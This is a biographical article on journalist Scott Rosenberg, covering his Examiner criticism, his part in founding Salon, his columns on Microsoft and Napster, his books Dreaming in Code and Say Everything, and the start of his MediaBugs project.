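# Scott Rosenberg: Salon co-founder, author and former Axios technology editor

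## From newspaper critic to Salon, up to 2003

Scott Rosenberg is an American journalist and editor who has written about digital culture since 1991 and published on the Web since 1994. (He is not the screenwriter Scott Rosenberg, who wrote *Con Air*.) He began as a theater and film critic, helped found the online magazine Salon in 1995, and worked there until July 2007. His two books are *Dreaming in Code* (2007), on why software is hard to make, and *Say Everything* (2009), a history of blogging. He edited the environmental news site Grist from 2011 to 2014. In March 2018 he joined the news company Axios, where he became managing editor for technology. In *Well, hello. It's been a while*, a blog post dated 1 December 2025, he announced that he had left Axios, mostly out of exhaustion, and was focusing on Our Web, a planned podcast and newsletter on the history of the Web.

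### The Examiner and the strike paper

Rosenberg graduated from Harvard and started out reviewing plays and films for newspapers in Boston and San Francisco, according to Grist's *Salon co-founder and award-winning author joins pioneering green news site* (2011). In San Francisco he wrote for the Examiner, the city's evening daily. In a tenth-anniversary history for Salon (2005), Gary Kamiya, an Examiner colleague who also went on to co-found Salon, called him a first-rate critic and marveled that someone who knew Samuel Beckett's work well also knew so much about the Web.

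From 1991, Rosenberg wrote for the Examiner about what he called "digital culture", a phrase few people understood at the time. He set himself rules not to hype technology, attack it by reflex, or review products that readers could not yet get. He later posted these rules with the columns in *Scott Rosenberg's Digital Culture Archive*.

The columns still read like a critic's work. In May 1995 he reviewed *Puppet Motel*, a CD-ROM by the performance artist Laurie Anderson, and in June he dismissed most movie websites as advertising by media conglomerates for their old products. That July he described how a group of online critics had taken apart a *Time* cover story on "cyberporn", and the study behind it, line by line. In an April column listed in his index for 1995, he argued that the Web needed no yellow pages because its links already made it the best guide to itself. That judgment did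 not last, as search engines soon became the way most people found anything on the Web.

By then he had already moved from writing about the Internet to publishing on it because of a strike. In early November 1994, workers walked out at the Examiner and its morning rival, the Chronicle, which had separate newsrooms but shared a business operation. The dispute involved 2,600 employees in nine unions and lasted two weeks, M.L. Stein reported in the trade magazine *Editor & Publisher*. The settlement gave them $106 a week more in wages and benefits, phased in over five years.

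During those two weeks, members of the Newspaper Guild, the journalists' union, published a strike paper on the Web, the San Francisco Free Press. Lasica (1998) writes in *Breakthrough On The Web* that Rosenberg learned HTML, the markup language of Web pages, virtually overnight and launched the paper with three union colleagues. In *About Scott Rosenberg and this blog*, Rosenberg says only that he was one of its editors.

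Strikers also took their scoops to the radio, and the stories spread quickly on the Internet. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that on the second full day of the strike, a Chronicle reporter then working for the Free Press went on public radio with a story about a former housekeeper of Senator Dianne Feinstein. The story reached the Internet before the immigration service said that it was based on incomplete information.

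Rosenberg recalled in *Free Press milestone memories* (2004) that the choice between walking a picket line and posting files to the Web had been easy. Going back to the newsroom afterwards was an anticlimax, and he resolved to move his career to the Web as fast as he could.

### Kludge and the one-person magazine

His first attempt was a magazine he would write and publish alone. In early 1995 he posted a prototype called Kludge, an engineers' word for a clumsy fix that works. His January 1995 Examiner column, *Guerrilla Publishers Fan Out on the Net*, profiled Adam Engst and Aaron Barnhart, who had already succeeded at publishing on their own. Engst's weekly newsletter on Macintosh computers reached about 110,000 people by his own estimate, and Barnhart sent news of late-night television to more than 10,000. The press critic A.J. Liebling wrote in 1960 that freedom of the press belongs only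 to those who own one. Rosenberg thought the line might need revising, since anyone with a computer and a connection could now publish without paper, ink or postage.

Rosenberg was cautious about the money in online publishing. Some enthusiasts expected readers to soon pay a fraction of a cent per visit, but most of his subjects earned their living in other ways. Barnhart, for example, worked in a Chicago real estate office. Rosenberg advised would-be publishers to keep their day jobs. Kludge ended because he found he could not run a publication alone while working full time at the Examiner. Later that year, he began meeting with a group that had a larger plan.

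### Founding Salon

David Talbot, the Examiner's arts editor, had wanted for some time to start a magazine, but no investor would give him $5 million for a print one. Kamiya recalled that Talbot knew little about the Internet except that a magazine there would cost far less. Richard Gingras, an executive at Apple, put up $60,000, and in August 1995 Talbot left the paper with the editor Andrew Ross and the designer Mignon Khargie. Rosenberg, Kamiya and the television critic Joyce Millman followed in the fall, and Laura Miller, a freelancer, joined them.

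Accounts of the funding that followed differ slightly. In Kamiya's history, Talbot says that Apple withdrew its support and that Adobe Ventures, the software company's investment fund, rescued the project with $2 million before launch. Lasica puts Adobe's investment after the first issue. Salon's launch announcement, *San Francisco Journalists Bring Wit and Smarts to the World Wide Web* (1995), lists Apple, Adobe Ventures and the bookseller Borders as backers, which supports Talbot's timing of the Adobe investment but suggests that the break with Apple was not complete. The first issue appeared on 20 November 1995 at salon1999.com, because a hair salon owner in Texas held the better address.

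Rosenberg has never claimed that founding Salon was his idea. When Talbot stepped down as editor, Rosenberg wrote on his blog, Wordyard (2005), that he had learned the technical side of the Internet in 1994 but knew nothing about raising money or starting a company. Talbot was the one who believed that an independent site could support itself financially.

### Working out what a Web magazine was

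The founders brought print habits with them, including publishing in issues. Salon came out every two weeks at first, went weekly in April 1996, and began publishing every weekday in February 1997, which immediately raised traffic by 40 percent. In a February 2020 podcast interview with Simon Owens, *How Axios tries to create truly differentiated content*, Rosenberg explained that readers had arrived in large numbers on the day a new issue appeared and then vanished until the next one. According to Owens, Salon started as a weekly and went daily within a year, but Lasica and Kamiya, who wrote much closer to the events, both describe a biweekly that took about fifteen months to go daily. Rosenberg said the staff needed some four years to drop the idea of "issues" altogether.

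PBS noted in a 2009 feature on Rosenberg that it was not yet obvious to put the newest item at the top of a page, as every blog later did. Talbot told the designers to keep pages simple, and Salon left out the multimedia features that overloaded slow modems. He also wanted stories to be shorter than in print, but Kamiya thought readers would learn to read long ones on a screen.

Server logs gave editors an exact count of each story's readers, which newspapers had never had. Kamiya found the counts thrilling and then depressing, because half the readers of any piece left after its first page. The founders also hoped to bring readers into the magazine through a discussion forum, Table Talk. The forum drew plenty of discussion, but the editors had little success organizing it.

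Rosenberg was Salon's first technology editor and, in his own words, its "all-around Web geek". He also kept reviewing, and an index of his Salon pieces from 1997 and 1998 includes reviews of the films *Gattaca* and *Event Horizon* among the technology columns. He later became managing editor, a job Ross still held in mid-1998. By early 2000, Rosenberg was running a newsroom and had four-month-old twins at home, as he recalled in *When MP3 was young* (2009). He was busy enough to forget that the radio program *Fresh Air* had recorded a tryout commentary by him and never broadcast it.

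Salon became nationally known in 1998 when it revealed a past affair of Henry Hyde, the congressman who chaired the House Judiciary Committee while it considered the impeachment of President Clinton. According to Kamiya, 57 other news organizations had passed on the story. Rosenberg told Owens that it was Salon's first viral story. He said the Drudge Report, a popular page of news links, picked it up, and television stations could then cover the affair by reporting that Salon had reported it.

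### Microsoft

The Microsoft antitrust case was Rosenberg's longest-running subject as a technology writer. Salon's *All about Microsoft* (1999), a guide to the magazine's coverage that the staff kept adding to, lists two dozen pieces by him, the first from December 1995.

In October 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by making computer manufacturers install its browser, Internet Explorer, along with Windows 95. Microsoft answered that customers wanted the browser and the operating system joined. Rosenberg rejected that defense in Salon's *Microsoft to feds* (1997), writing that few users had asked for this and that Microsoft needed a selling point its rival Netscape could not match. But he also doubted that a court could separate browser code from operating-system code quickly or competently. The government had pursued IBM for 13 years from 1969,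 and by the end smaller machines had overtaken the mainframes at issue.

Six months later, in *Free the Windows source code?* (1998), Rosenberg suggested that Microsoft make Windows open source, so that anyone could read, change and redistribute its code. Netscape had just done this with its browser. He argued partly from reliability. Advocates such as the programmer Eric Raymond held that commercial programs had grown too large for any one company to test, and Windows 98 had crashed that week while Bill Gates was demonstrating it. Rosenberg also argued that letting anyone build on Windows would end Microsoft's monopoly, and the antitrust lawsuit with it. He granted that Microsoft earned billions from Windows and would have to be far weaker before it considered the idea. That concession leaves the column closer to a thought experiment than a proposal, since there would hardly be a need for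 an antitrust case against a company weak enough to agree.

In a June 1999 Salon article, when the government was apparently winning its case against Microsoft, Rosenberg discussed the possible penalties. He spent little time on nationalization and more on a breakup, which could either separate Windows from Microsoft's other businesses or create several companies, each with the full set of products.

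Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against Microsoft on 3 April 2000. In Salon's *Software outlaw roams the streets!* (2000), Rosenberg accepted the verdict but doubted that it would matter much. He called Microsoft's victory over Netscape a negative achievement, because it ensured that nobody would find out whether the browser could have become a platform for other programs and weakened the hold of Windows. Appeals would take perhaps two more years, he wrote, during which Microsoft could move into handheld devices, servers and online commerce, and no penalty could bring back software that nobody had been able to write. He was right to expect little from the penalty. In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out Jackson's order to break up the company. His fears about the new markets proved less accurate, since Microsoft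 came to dominate neither handheld devices nor online commerce.

### Napster

Rosenberg wrote about online music as a user of Napster, a free program first released in 1999 that let people copy MP3 songs from one another's computers. In *The Napster files*, published in Salon in February 2000, he described a stranger downloading Aimee Mann songs from him as he typed. He compared Napster to VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, and Mosaic, the browser that opened the Web to ordinary users, because each had given an early view of a change that was coming whatever happened to the product. He predicted that the CD would disappear and that online distribution would never be as profitable or as easy to control. He argued that if the record companies sued Napster, somebody would build a version that was harder to sue, and that if they sued its users, they would be suing their best customers.

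Readers asked why he excused lawbreaking that cheated artists. He replied that August in a column that Adam Rifkin (2000) copied to a mailing list as *How Napster turns otherwise upstanding citizens into outlaws*. He argued that laws depend on social consensus, and that when some 20 million people ignore one, as American drivers had ignored the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, legislators must eventually change it. He added that people trading songs did not feel like thieves because copying an album doesn't take it from its owner. He thought most of them were impatient rather than cheap, and he advised the labels to cut CD prices and sell convenient online access at a low price, "but not zero".

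The speed-limit comparison explains why enforcement was failing, but it is much less useful for answering the question about artists, because widespread copying can be impossible to stop and still cost musicians money. On that point, Rosenberg mostly replied that the labels already passed on too little of what they earned.

By July 2001 court pressure had taken Napster offline, and in Salon's *Revenge of the file-sharing masses!* (2001) Rosenberg followed its users to Gnutella, KaZaA and many other services. He wrote that the lawsuit had in effect set a new test for file-sharing software, and that the programs most likely to survive were decentralized, noncommercial ones that nobody could easily sue. That would leave the music industry suing individual fans, which he called "commercial suicide". He ended by noting that Napster use and music sales had both fallen that year and inviting readers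 to connect the two, a weak inference given that 2001 was also a year of recession.

The lawsuits against individuals began in September 2003. The industry survived, though its revenue shrank for years. It recovered largely through subscription services that offer nearly every label's catalog for a modest fee, which is close to what he had recommended.

### The stock offering and the crash

While Rosenberg was covering these companies, Salon became a publicly traded internet company itself. In 1998 it had 27 editorial employees and expected a profit by early 1999. It did not make that profit, but it raised $25 million by selling shares to the public in 1999. In a fact sheet that July, Salon (1999) called itself an "Internet media company" with 11 sites and two online communities. The staff grew from eight people at the start to 148 at its largest. Kamiya remembered sitting for two hours in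 a meeting where newly hired business managers debated whether the magazine should sell knives or wine.

Technology stocks began to collapse in the spring of 2000. Salon's readership held up, and in its fifth-anniversary announcement that November the company reported 2.6 million users and 45 million page views a month (Salon, 2000). But advertising could not cover the costs, and two years after the offering the company could barely meet its payroll. It laid off staff, and one year the staff held a Christmas party just after learning that the magazine might close within two months. The shares, which had traded at $15.13, fell as low as one cent.

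Rosenberg has said he became managing editor just in time for the bubble to inflate and burst. In July 2002 he started a blog under Salon Blogs, a program he ran for the magazine. That August, in *Up, down, turn around* (2002), he discussed Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen's prediction that another boom was likely because the technology was maturing just when people expected nothing from it. Rosenberg was inclined to agree, and recalled that in 1999 nobody had wanted to hear that markets could fall.

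Salon survived by asking readers to pay. It launched a subscription program, Salon Premium, in April 2001, when most publishers still assumed that Web readers would refuse. Rosenberg told Owens that subscriptions grew in the months before the Iraq war, which Salon opposed while much of the press supported it, and that they peaked at about 80,000. He said many of those subscribers were paying simply to support the journalism. Talbot told WNYC Studios in 2005 that the magazine had just made its first quarterly profit, of $400,000.

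## Dreaming in Code and why software is hard to make, 2003 to 2008

Rosenberg's first book, *Dreaming in Code* (2007), grew out of a troubled software launch at Salon, which he describes in the opening chapter, "Software Time." In May 2000 he was in charge of replacing the magazine's content management system, which stored its articles and assembled them into Web pages. The lead programmer had declared the work finished and flown to Hawaii. At five in the morning on launch day, the database was still not passing articles to the programs that built the pages, and two million readers were about to find only old news. The staff got the new site up at nine and spent weeks repairing it.

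It bothered him that many companies had built such systems before. He assumed that somebody understood the problem better than he did, so he began reading and found that Salon's experience was close to normal. He cites a 2002 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which estimated that software errors cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year. He adds that two in three projects ran significantly late or over budget or were canceled.

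Rosenberg started *Dreaming in Code* in 2003, took leave from Salon in 2005 to write it, and published it with Crown in January 2007. In *Scott Rosenberg*, an interview for the magazine CIO Insight (Cone, 2007), he said that books about technology tended to skip the programming, the way old movies cut from the bedroom door to the next morning. He wanted to show the missing part, and first planned to follow five or six projects, starting with Chandler, which was in the news. Chandler became the only project he followed, and the book alternates between its story and chapters on what earlier programmers had thought about the same difficulties.

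### Kapor's plan for Chandler

Mitch Kapor made his name in the 1980s with the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. In 2001 he started a nonprofit, the Open Source Applications Foundation (OSAF), and funded it with $5 million. Its product, Chandler, was named after the mystery writer Raymond Chandler. It was meant to handle calendars, email, to-do lists and notes that fit nowhere else.

Early on, people talked about Chandler as a free replacement for Microsoft Outlook, according to Linux Today's *Status Report*, but Kapor wanted more. Since at least 1990, he had criticized computers for making people file everything in nested folders. The broadest version of Chandler would have let users organize all their data without that hierarchy. Kapor also hoped to show that open-source methods could produce original desktop software, not only copies of commercial programs.

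The people he hired seemed qualified for the job. Andy Hertzfeld had written central parts of the first Macintosh operating system, and Lou Montulli had written key parts of the Netscape browser. A summary of Rosenberg's *Dreaming in Code* talk at Microsoft describes the original plan as a "one year race".

Kapor had tried something similar before, at a company called On Technology. In 2004 he told the Chandler team the good news was that he had shut that effort down before it got this far. In *Scott Rosenberg, Dreaming in Code*, a two-week discussion on the online community the Well, Rosenberg (2007) guessed that Kapor kept going through so many delays because he was determined not to repeat that outcome, but said he didn't know this for a fact.

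### How the schedule slipped

The team completed its first, internal version in February 2003. In May a dozen programmers spent a week in meetings about "snakes", their name for important problems that they could not agree how to attack. On 17 July their manager, Michael Toy, went through everyone's task lists aloud. One programmer had 500 hours of work to finish before the next release, but it was less than two months away, which left him at most about 350 working hours.

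Rosenberg spends much of that chapter on bug number 44, which made the screen flicker when a user resized a Chandler window. John Anderson, the lead programmer, had listed the bug in January and estimated that he needed four hours to fix it. Six months later the flicker was still there, because the cause was in wxWidgets, outside code that Chandler was built on. Anderson could wait for the wxWidgets developers to fix it or look for a way around it, but he could not say how long either would take. He compared the work to a treasure hunt in which everything depends on finding the first clue. A younger colleague, Jed Burgess, pointed out that the uncertainty compounded, since each programmer's estimate depended on somebody else's. The group decided to label bugs of this kind, and Toy tagged number 44 "scary".

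The flicker is a small example of what the programmer Joel Spolsky calls a leaky abstraction, an idea Rosenberg discusses at length in the book. Programmers build on layers of other people's code so that they can ignore the details underneath. This saves a lot of effort, but when something breaks in a lower layer, they have to learn those details after all, and each new layer makes the worst bugs harder to trace.

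Chandler's larger delays came from its design. Anderson told the July meeting that the team did not always have a blueprint to build from. The developers also had trouble agreeing on words for the new concepts they wanted to introduce, and without shared words they could not divide the work. In the Well discussion (Bissex, Leung and Rosenberg 2007), Ted Leung, who joined OSAF about halfway through the book's story, said the team had struggled to balance building an application with building a platform for other applications. He said they had also tried to develop every part of the application at once. Another participant, Christian Crumlish, found it frustrating to read about programmers who could never do one thing until they had done another.

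Some basic choices did not last. Scholz (2007), in *Interview with Scott Rosenberg*, describes Chandler as a peer-to-peer program, in which users' computers would exchange data directly, but the version that OSAF released in 2007 came with a central server. Partway through the project, Kapor made himself development manager. People could download and run versions 0.3 and 0.4 but couldn't do much with them. The team made better progress once it decided to finish the calendar first.

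Rosenberg stopped watching the project after three years, when the program was still unfinished. The subtitle of *Dreaming in Code* lists two dozen programmers and 4,732 bugs. In Salon's *Software is hard* (2007), he told his colleague Andrew Leonard that the story was dramatic in the way that *Waiting for Godot* is.

### Brooks's Law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks stated what became Brooks's Law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He had seen IBM try this obvious remedy in the 1960s, when the operating system for its System/360 mainframe fell behind, and the new programmers made matters worse. Rosenberg explains the reasoning behind the law in *Doomed*, the chapter that opens with Toy's meeting.

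Managers used to estimate work in man-months, as if a job that takes ten people six months would take sixty people one. Brooks argued that this holds only when workers can divide a task without talking to one another. When people join a software project, the experienced programmers have to stop and teach them, and then everybody has to divide up the work again. Some steps cannot overlap, and Brooks compared them to pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. He also found that a great programmer could do ten times as much as a mediocre one, so the amount of work done in a man-month depended on the programmer.

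The effort of communicating grows faster than the team. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who can misunderstand each other, so 5 people form 10 pairs and 20 people form 190. Chandler's dozen programmers in 2003 formed 66 pairs, and OSAF's 27 paid staff at the start of 2008 formed 351. These are upper limits, since most pairs in a well-organized group rarely need to talk.

Brooks's Law explains only part of what went wrong with Chandler, because the team was already far behind when it had just a dozen programmers. Brooks's observation that programmers were optimists who expected to fix each bug quickly fits July 2003 better. He estimated that writing code took a sixth of a project's time and testing and repair took half, but few managers planned for that.

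A programmer working alone avoids the communication problems of a team and can keep the whole design in mind. Rosenberg accepts that lone programmers have produced many of the field's breakthroughs, but he points out that much of the software people now depend on is too large for one person to write.

### Rosenberg's Law

Everyone who wrote about software seemed to have a law, so Rosenberg half-jokingly proposed his own: "Software is easy to make, except when you want it to do something new." Publishers Weekly's review of *Dreaming in Code* quotes the corollary, that "the only software worth making is software that does something new."

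Rosenberg argues that it is hard to estimate how long new software will take to write. A builder who has put up many two-story houses knows roughly how long the next one will take. Programmers who repeat familiar work have the same advantage, and Rosenberg granted in the Salon interview that narrow, fully specified jobs, such as the code for a single device, can finish on schedule. But software costs almost nothing to copy, so there is little reason to write a program that already exists. People commission new software for its new parts, and programmers have no earlier work on which to base an estimate for those parts.

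Programmers also add novelty that the job does not require. They choose to write their own code rather than learn someone else's, an observation Rosenberg takes from the software designer Larry Constantine. They may be right that this is faster, but the new code has not had years of use in which other people found the bugs.

In October 2007 Rosenberg blogged about a paper by the computer scientist Daniel Berry that reaches nearly the same conclusion and gives a clearer reason for it. Programmers have written so many compilers, which translate code into instructions for a machine, that writing another is almost routine. When a problem is new, people discover what they want the program to do only as they build it, so the requirements keep changing.

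Reviewing the book in the Wall Street Journal, Paul Boutin asked whether MySpace and YouTube, which had gone from half-baked ideas to billion-dollar businesses while Rosenberg was writing, had been hard to make or did nothing new. Rosenberg (2007) answered on his blog that neither was the first of its kind, that both had made things people already did online much easier, and that their buyers had paid for the users more than for the code. He also thought that Web programs had a real advantage because their makers could improve them in small steps without asking users to install updates.

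That answer keeps the first half of the law intact but contradicts the second. If YouTube's software did nothing new, then some software is well worth making without doing anything new. The law works better as a warning that the less a project resembles earlier ones, the less anyone should trust its schedule.

### The bet on the Turing test

The book's original ending discusses a bet Kapor made in 2002 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and will go to a charity the winner chooses.

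In Rosenberg's summary of the two positions on the Well, Kurzweil thinks a machine with humanlike intelligence is inevitable and will be a step toward the "Singularity", when machines surpass human intelligence and transform civilization. Kapor takes what Rosenberg called the humanist view, that some aspects of human intelligence depend on having a mind and a body in one organism, and that reproducing them in silicon is much further off than "the AI true believers think". That phrase suggests Rosenberg leaned toward Kapor's view.

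The subject came up because another participant, Gail Williams, had mentioned a scenario by the novelist Vernor Vinge in which the Singularity never arrives because huge software projects keep failing. That would connect the bet directly to the book's theme, though Kapor's own argument is about human nature, not late software. Forecasters on Metaculus have given Kurzweil's side an 85 percent chance in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*

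### What critics and programmers said

Rosenberg's book about an unfinished calendar program reached a fifth hardcover printing within a year. Spolsky had helped sales by recommending it before he had read it. In a 2007 Joel on Software post, also titled "Dreaming in Code", he wrote that Rosenberg understood software development better than any other journalist covering it.

On the jacket of *Dreaming in Code*, James Fallows of The Atlantic called the book the first true successor to *The Soul of a New Machine*, Tracy Kidder's account of engineers building a computer. Several reviewers disagreed. Lilly (2007), in *Dreaming in Code, by Scott Rosenberg*, rejected the comparison, though he was on OSAF's board and admitted he was too involved to review the book properly. Berkun, in *Book review*, enjoyed the book but missed the drama and passion of Kidder's story. He thought Chandler's team might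 represent the average software team but not the best ones.

Harry Lewis, a Harvard computer scientist, pressed that last point much harder in *Talented Eccentrics* (Harvard Magazine, 2007). Chandler had begun without much of a specification and had no visible budget. Its main funder had appointed himself manager, which Lewis compared to lawyers representing themselves in court. A reader therefore could not tell whether software was inherently hard to make or ordinary management would have rescued the project. Rosenberg had anticipated some of this criticism. In the middle of the book, he imagines software developers throwing it across the room because the Chandler team is making every known mistake.

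Rosenberg replied on the Well that calling Chandler idiosyncratic was a way to avoid his broader conclusion. He asked why there were still so many disasters if the industry had solved these problems. He said Salon's small team had failed, OSAF's medium-sized team was struggling, and Microsoft's huge teams had taken twice as long as planned on Windows Vista.

Those examples show that late projects are common, which Lewis had not denied, but not that novelty is the cause. Salon's system fits Rosenberg's Law poorly, since Rosenberg himself says many others had already built such a system, and he admits in the book that his team had not tested it well enough. But Lewis named no equally ambitious project that conventional management had delivered on time, so his review doesn't test his alternative either.

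Earl Crabb, a programmer on the Well, said that his teams in the 1970s and 1980s had estimated their work quite accurately, including one program of 250,000 lines that took 15 man-years. He explained that the work split into fairly easy pieces and that the operating system was simple enough to predict. Chandler had neither advantage, since it had to look the same on several kinds of computer, each with its own bugs.

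Bryan Cantrill, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, said in a talk at Google that *Dreaming in Code* "sucks". He later wrote that Rosenberg had picked a doomed project, Chandler, and that software, being close to mathematics, can reach absolute perfection. Rosenberg answered in November 2007 that he had chosen Chandler because he thought it had a reasonable chance of success. He wrote that an algorithm may be perfect, but a working program depends on hardware and other software that keep changing, and sooner or later some change breaks it.

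Brian Slesinsky, another programmer on the Well, worried that readers would come to accept disaster as a necessary result of ambition. Rosenberg had always said he was not writing a book of advice, but he gave some in this discussion. He said teams should work in small steps, limit or at least stagger their ambitions, and not assume that schedules or requirements will hold. He also thought Chandler should have finished one useful feature at a time, so that people could start using it and say what was wrong.

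### What became of Chandler

When the book came out, OSAF was planning a preview release for April 2007, but it didn't arrive until September. Thousands of people were soon downloading the program and opening accounts, but Kapor had already told the developers that he would stop funding the project after 2008. On 7 January 2008 the project's leader, Katie Capps Parlante, cut the paid staff from 27 to 10, as OSAF (2008) announced the next day. Kapor left the board and promised a smaller sum to cover the transition. Rosenberg (2008), *OSAF cuts back*, quotes Kapor describing the result as "a working subset of a grand vision."

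The layoffs came too late for the new epilogue in the paperback, published that February, so Rosenberg covered them on his blog. He gave Chandler good odds of continuing in some form, but thought it entirely possible that the foundation would be gone within a couple of years. He also wondered whether he was just unwilling to let go after spending so long on the story. Chandler 1.0 came out in August 2008. As the developer Hudson understood it, the foundation had spent about $8 million by early 2009, when it laid off most or all of its remaining programmers.

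## Wordyard, Say Everything and online journalism, 2002 to 2017

Rosenberg started his blog on 22 July 2002 through Salon Blogs, a program that also let the magazine's readers publish their own. A blog, short for weblog, is a website of dated posts, newest first, usually written by one person or a small group.

### Salon Blogs and Wordyard

Salon could not afford to build a blogging system, so it partnered with Userland Software, which supplied a program called Radio and ran the servers. In *Beginning* (2002), Rosenberg told readers they could be online in about five minutes. The first 30 days were free, and a year of software and hosting then cost $39.95. He reported in *Around Salon blogs* (2002) that about 75 people joined on the first day. The best-known Salon blogger was Julie Powell, who cooked her way through a Julia Child cookbook and turned her posts about it into the book *Julie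 & Julia*.

The program did little for Salon's business. Free services were already available elsewhere, and Radio stored each blogger's archive on the blogger's own hard drive, which made the archives hard to maintain. In December 2005, Userland's new spam filter began blocking comments that contained the word "socialism" because it includes the drug name "Cialis".

Salon stopped accepting new bloggers in February 2006. That July, Rosenberg moved his blog to Wordyard, a site he ran himself with the open-source program WordPress, as he explained in *The blog rebooted* (2006). He transferred more than 1,000 posts, about one for every weekday since he had started, but had to leave the readers' comments behind.

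By then he was working on a replacement, Open Salon. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that he had imagined an improvised project in which Salon would build something and then learn from its users what they wanted. Open Salon ran late, as had the software project he had just written a book about. After a year and a half, his team had prototypes but nothing close to ready for release.

Rosenberg left Salon in July 2007. He wrote in *A new chapter* (2007) that there was no single big reason, but that the slow progress had disappointed him and he had an idea for another book. Open Salon opened in August 2008 under Kerry Lauerman, and Rosenberg (2008) said he could take little credit for it.

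### The argument of Say Everything

Crown published Rosenberg's *Say Everything: How Blogging Began, What It's Becoming, and Why It Matters* in July 2009. He modeled it on *Hackers*, Steven Levy's history of early programmers, and considered calling it *Bloggers* in honor of Levy's book. Like Levy, he told the story through people, usually focusing on one or two bloggers for each part of the subject.

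Rosenberg starts with the format when he considers who blogged first. *Say Everything* describes the very first website as already a kind of blog, as Walker (2009) noted in *Soundbite*, an interview for the magazine Reason. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, listed new items at the top of that site, and Netscape did the same on its early "What's New?" page. Rosenberg told Walker that this was natural for the Web, which was mainly text that kept changing. Software could easily manage a list with the newest items first, and readers understood it at once.

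Judged by format alone, Berners-Lee has the best claim to the first blog. But by 2009 people expected more from a blog than a list of dated items, and the other features had come from several people. Justin Hall and Dave Winer, who founded Userland, were posting to personal sites by the mid-1990s. Jorn Barger, who published a running list of useful links, coined the word "weblog", though he thought the syllable "blog" was hideous, according to PBS NewsHour's *Conversation* (2009).

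Evan Williams helped bring blogging to a much larger public with Blogger, a free service launched in 1999. Rosenberg devotes a whole chapter to it. For the first year, people needed their own Web domain to use Blogger, which kept out most of the public but suited experienced Web users, who already had domains and liked the convenience. Rosenberg thought this was a very good way to start a company, although Williams and his colleagues had stumbled on it. When Blogger turned ten, its manager at Google, which had bought it, said users were writing 270,000 words a minute.

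Heather Armstrong lost her job as a Web developer over funny, merciless blog posts about her co-workers, and the name of her blog, Dooce, became slang for getting fired that way. She later wrote about motherhood and found a large, supportive readership. Rosenberg cited her as a counterexample to the view that all bloggers were spiteful.

Rosenberg had two main reasons for thinking that blogging mattered, one of which concerned journalism. Professional journalists often pointed out that no blogger could pay for a Baghdad bureau, and he agreed. But he had run a newsroom, and he told The Rumpus in *Conversations About the Internet #2* (2009) that newsrooms were short of resources too. Editors always had far more possible stories than reporters to cover them, while a blogger who cared about one subject could keep writing about it.

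His other reason was that future historians would have the words of a much wider range of people than any earlier period had left them. In a 2010 talk to WordPress users, he compared blogging to "auto-save for our entire culture". The comparison is too optimistic, because blogs survive only if somebody keeps paying for the servers and moves the files when a company stops hosting them. Rosenberg had experienced this problem in 2006, when he could not bring his readers' comments to Wordyard.

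### Critics of the book and of bloggers

Levy named *Say Everything* the best technology-related business book of 2009. Rosenberg reported in *Amazon reviews* (2009) that the San Francisco Chronicle's reviewer found the book "snappy", while the Seattle Times's reviewer found it a "slog".

An Amazon reviewer raised a more basic objection, that most bloggers "write solipsisms and only for themselves" and that most are also obnoxious and ignorant. Rosenberg quoted the review as one that other readers would know to discount. Though rude, it pointed to a real limit of his method. A history that follows a few memorable people can show what blogging made possible, but it reveals little about the millions of other blogs. Rosenberg told Walker that blogging is almost as varied as humanity, but this doesn't answer the objection, since much of what people write interests very few readers.

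In September 2009 the reporter Mark Bowden made a related complaint about political bloggers in The Atlantic. He had traced critics' use of the "wise Latina" remark against Supreme Court nominee Sonia Sotomayor to a conservative blogger, Morgen Richmond. Bowden argued that bloggers like Richmond looked for ammunition rather than truth, and that their work was replacing journalism.

Rosenberg praised the reporting but thought Bowden was angry with the wrong people. Richmond had not claimed to be a journalist, and the television networks, whose job was to look into the clip's context, had broadcast it without doing so. He also said honest writers were no rarer among bloggers than in the established press. He was right about the networks, but his defense assumes that professionals will check what bloggers find, and in the case Bowden described, they had not.

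### Readers and writers move to social networks

Within two years of the book's publication, newspapers were reporting that Facebook and Twitter had begun to replace blogs. Rosenberg disputed one such story, from the New York Times, in *Another misleading story reports that blogs 'r' dead* (2011). The share of American teenagers online who blogged had halved, from 28 percent in 2006 to 14 percent in 2009, but the share among all adults online had risen from 11 percent in late 2008 to 14 percent in 2010.

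Rosenberg expected people to use social networks for casual updates and blogs for more substantial writing, a change he had also discussed in a postscript to the paperback. He wrote that blogging might level off or decline, perhaps to a tenth of the online population, but that this would still be a remarkable number of people writing in public.

That same month Rosenberg warned about who controlled the networks. Journalists had been comparing unpaid contributors to serfs and galley slaves. He thought the comparison was silly when applied to pay, since nobody forced the contributors to write, but that it made more sense for people who published on sites owned by a company, as serfs worked land owned by a lord. He advised people to buy a domain and run their own blogs.

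By September 2014 he was writing about the blogging boom as something in the past. He welcomed announcements by several well-known bloggers that they were returning to their personal sites, but he doubted blogging would ever be fashionable again. He thought Twitter might be next to lose its most inventive users. People had moved from one online community to another before, and the networks were worth nothing without the posts their users wrote for free.

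A year later, in *Repetition ain't the way* (2015), he also conceded that blogs were no longer where writers gathered or developers tried new ideas, because Twitter and Facebook had taken over most of the conversation. "I didn't want that to be true, but it was," he wrote. A blogger who wanted readers now had to post constantly and promote every post on social media.

So his 2011 forecast was about half right. Blogs survived as a place for longer pieces, but he had underestimated how much they depended on the conversation that was moving to social networks. He could have foreseen this from his own account of the Web. In March 2010, when magazine publishers hoped that Apple's new iPad would let them charge for digital editions, he reminded them that the CD-ROM had failed because people would rather talk to one another than look at polished, static material. Social networks had the same advantage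 over blogs, because they made talking even easier.

### MediaBugs

Rosenberg's next project came out of his years as Salon's managing editor. He had answered readers' reports of errors one email at a time, but would have preferred to post his explanations publicly. While working on *Dreaming in Code*, he saw that open-source programmers kept public lists of bugs, and he told the SF Press Club that he thought newsrooms could use something similar. In June 2009 he won a two-year, $335,000 grant in the Knight Foundation's News Challenge contest.

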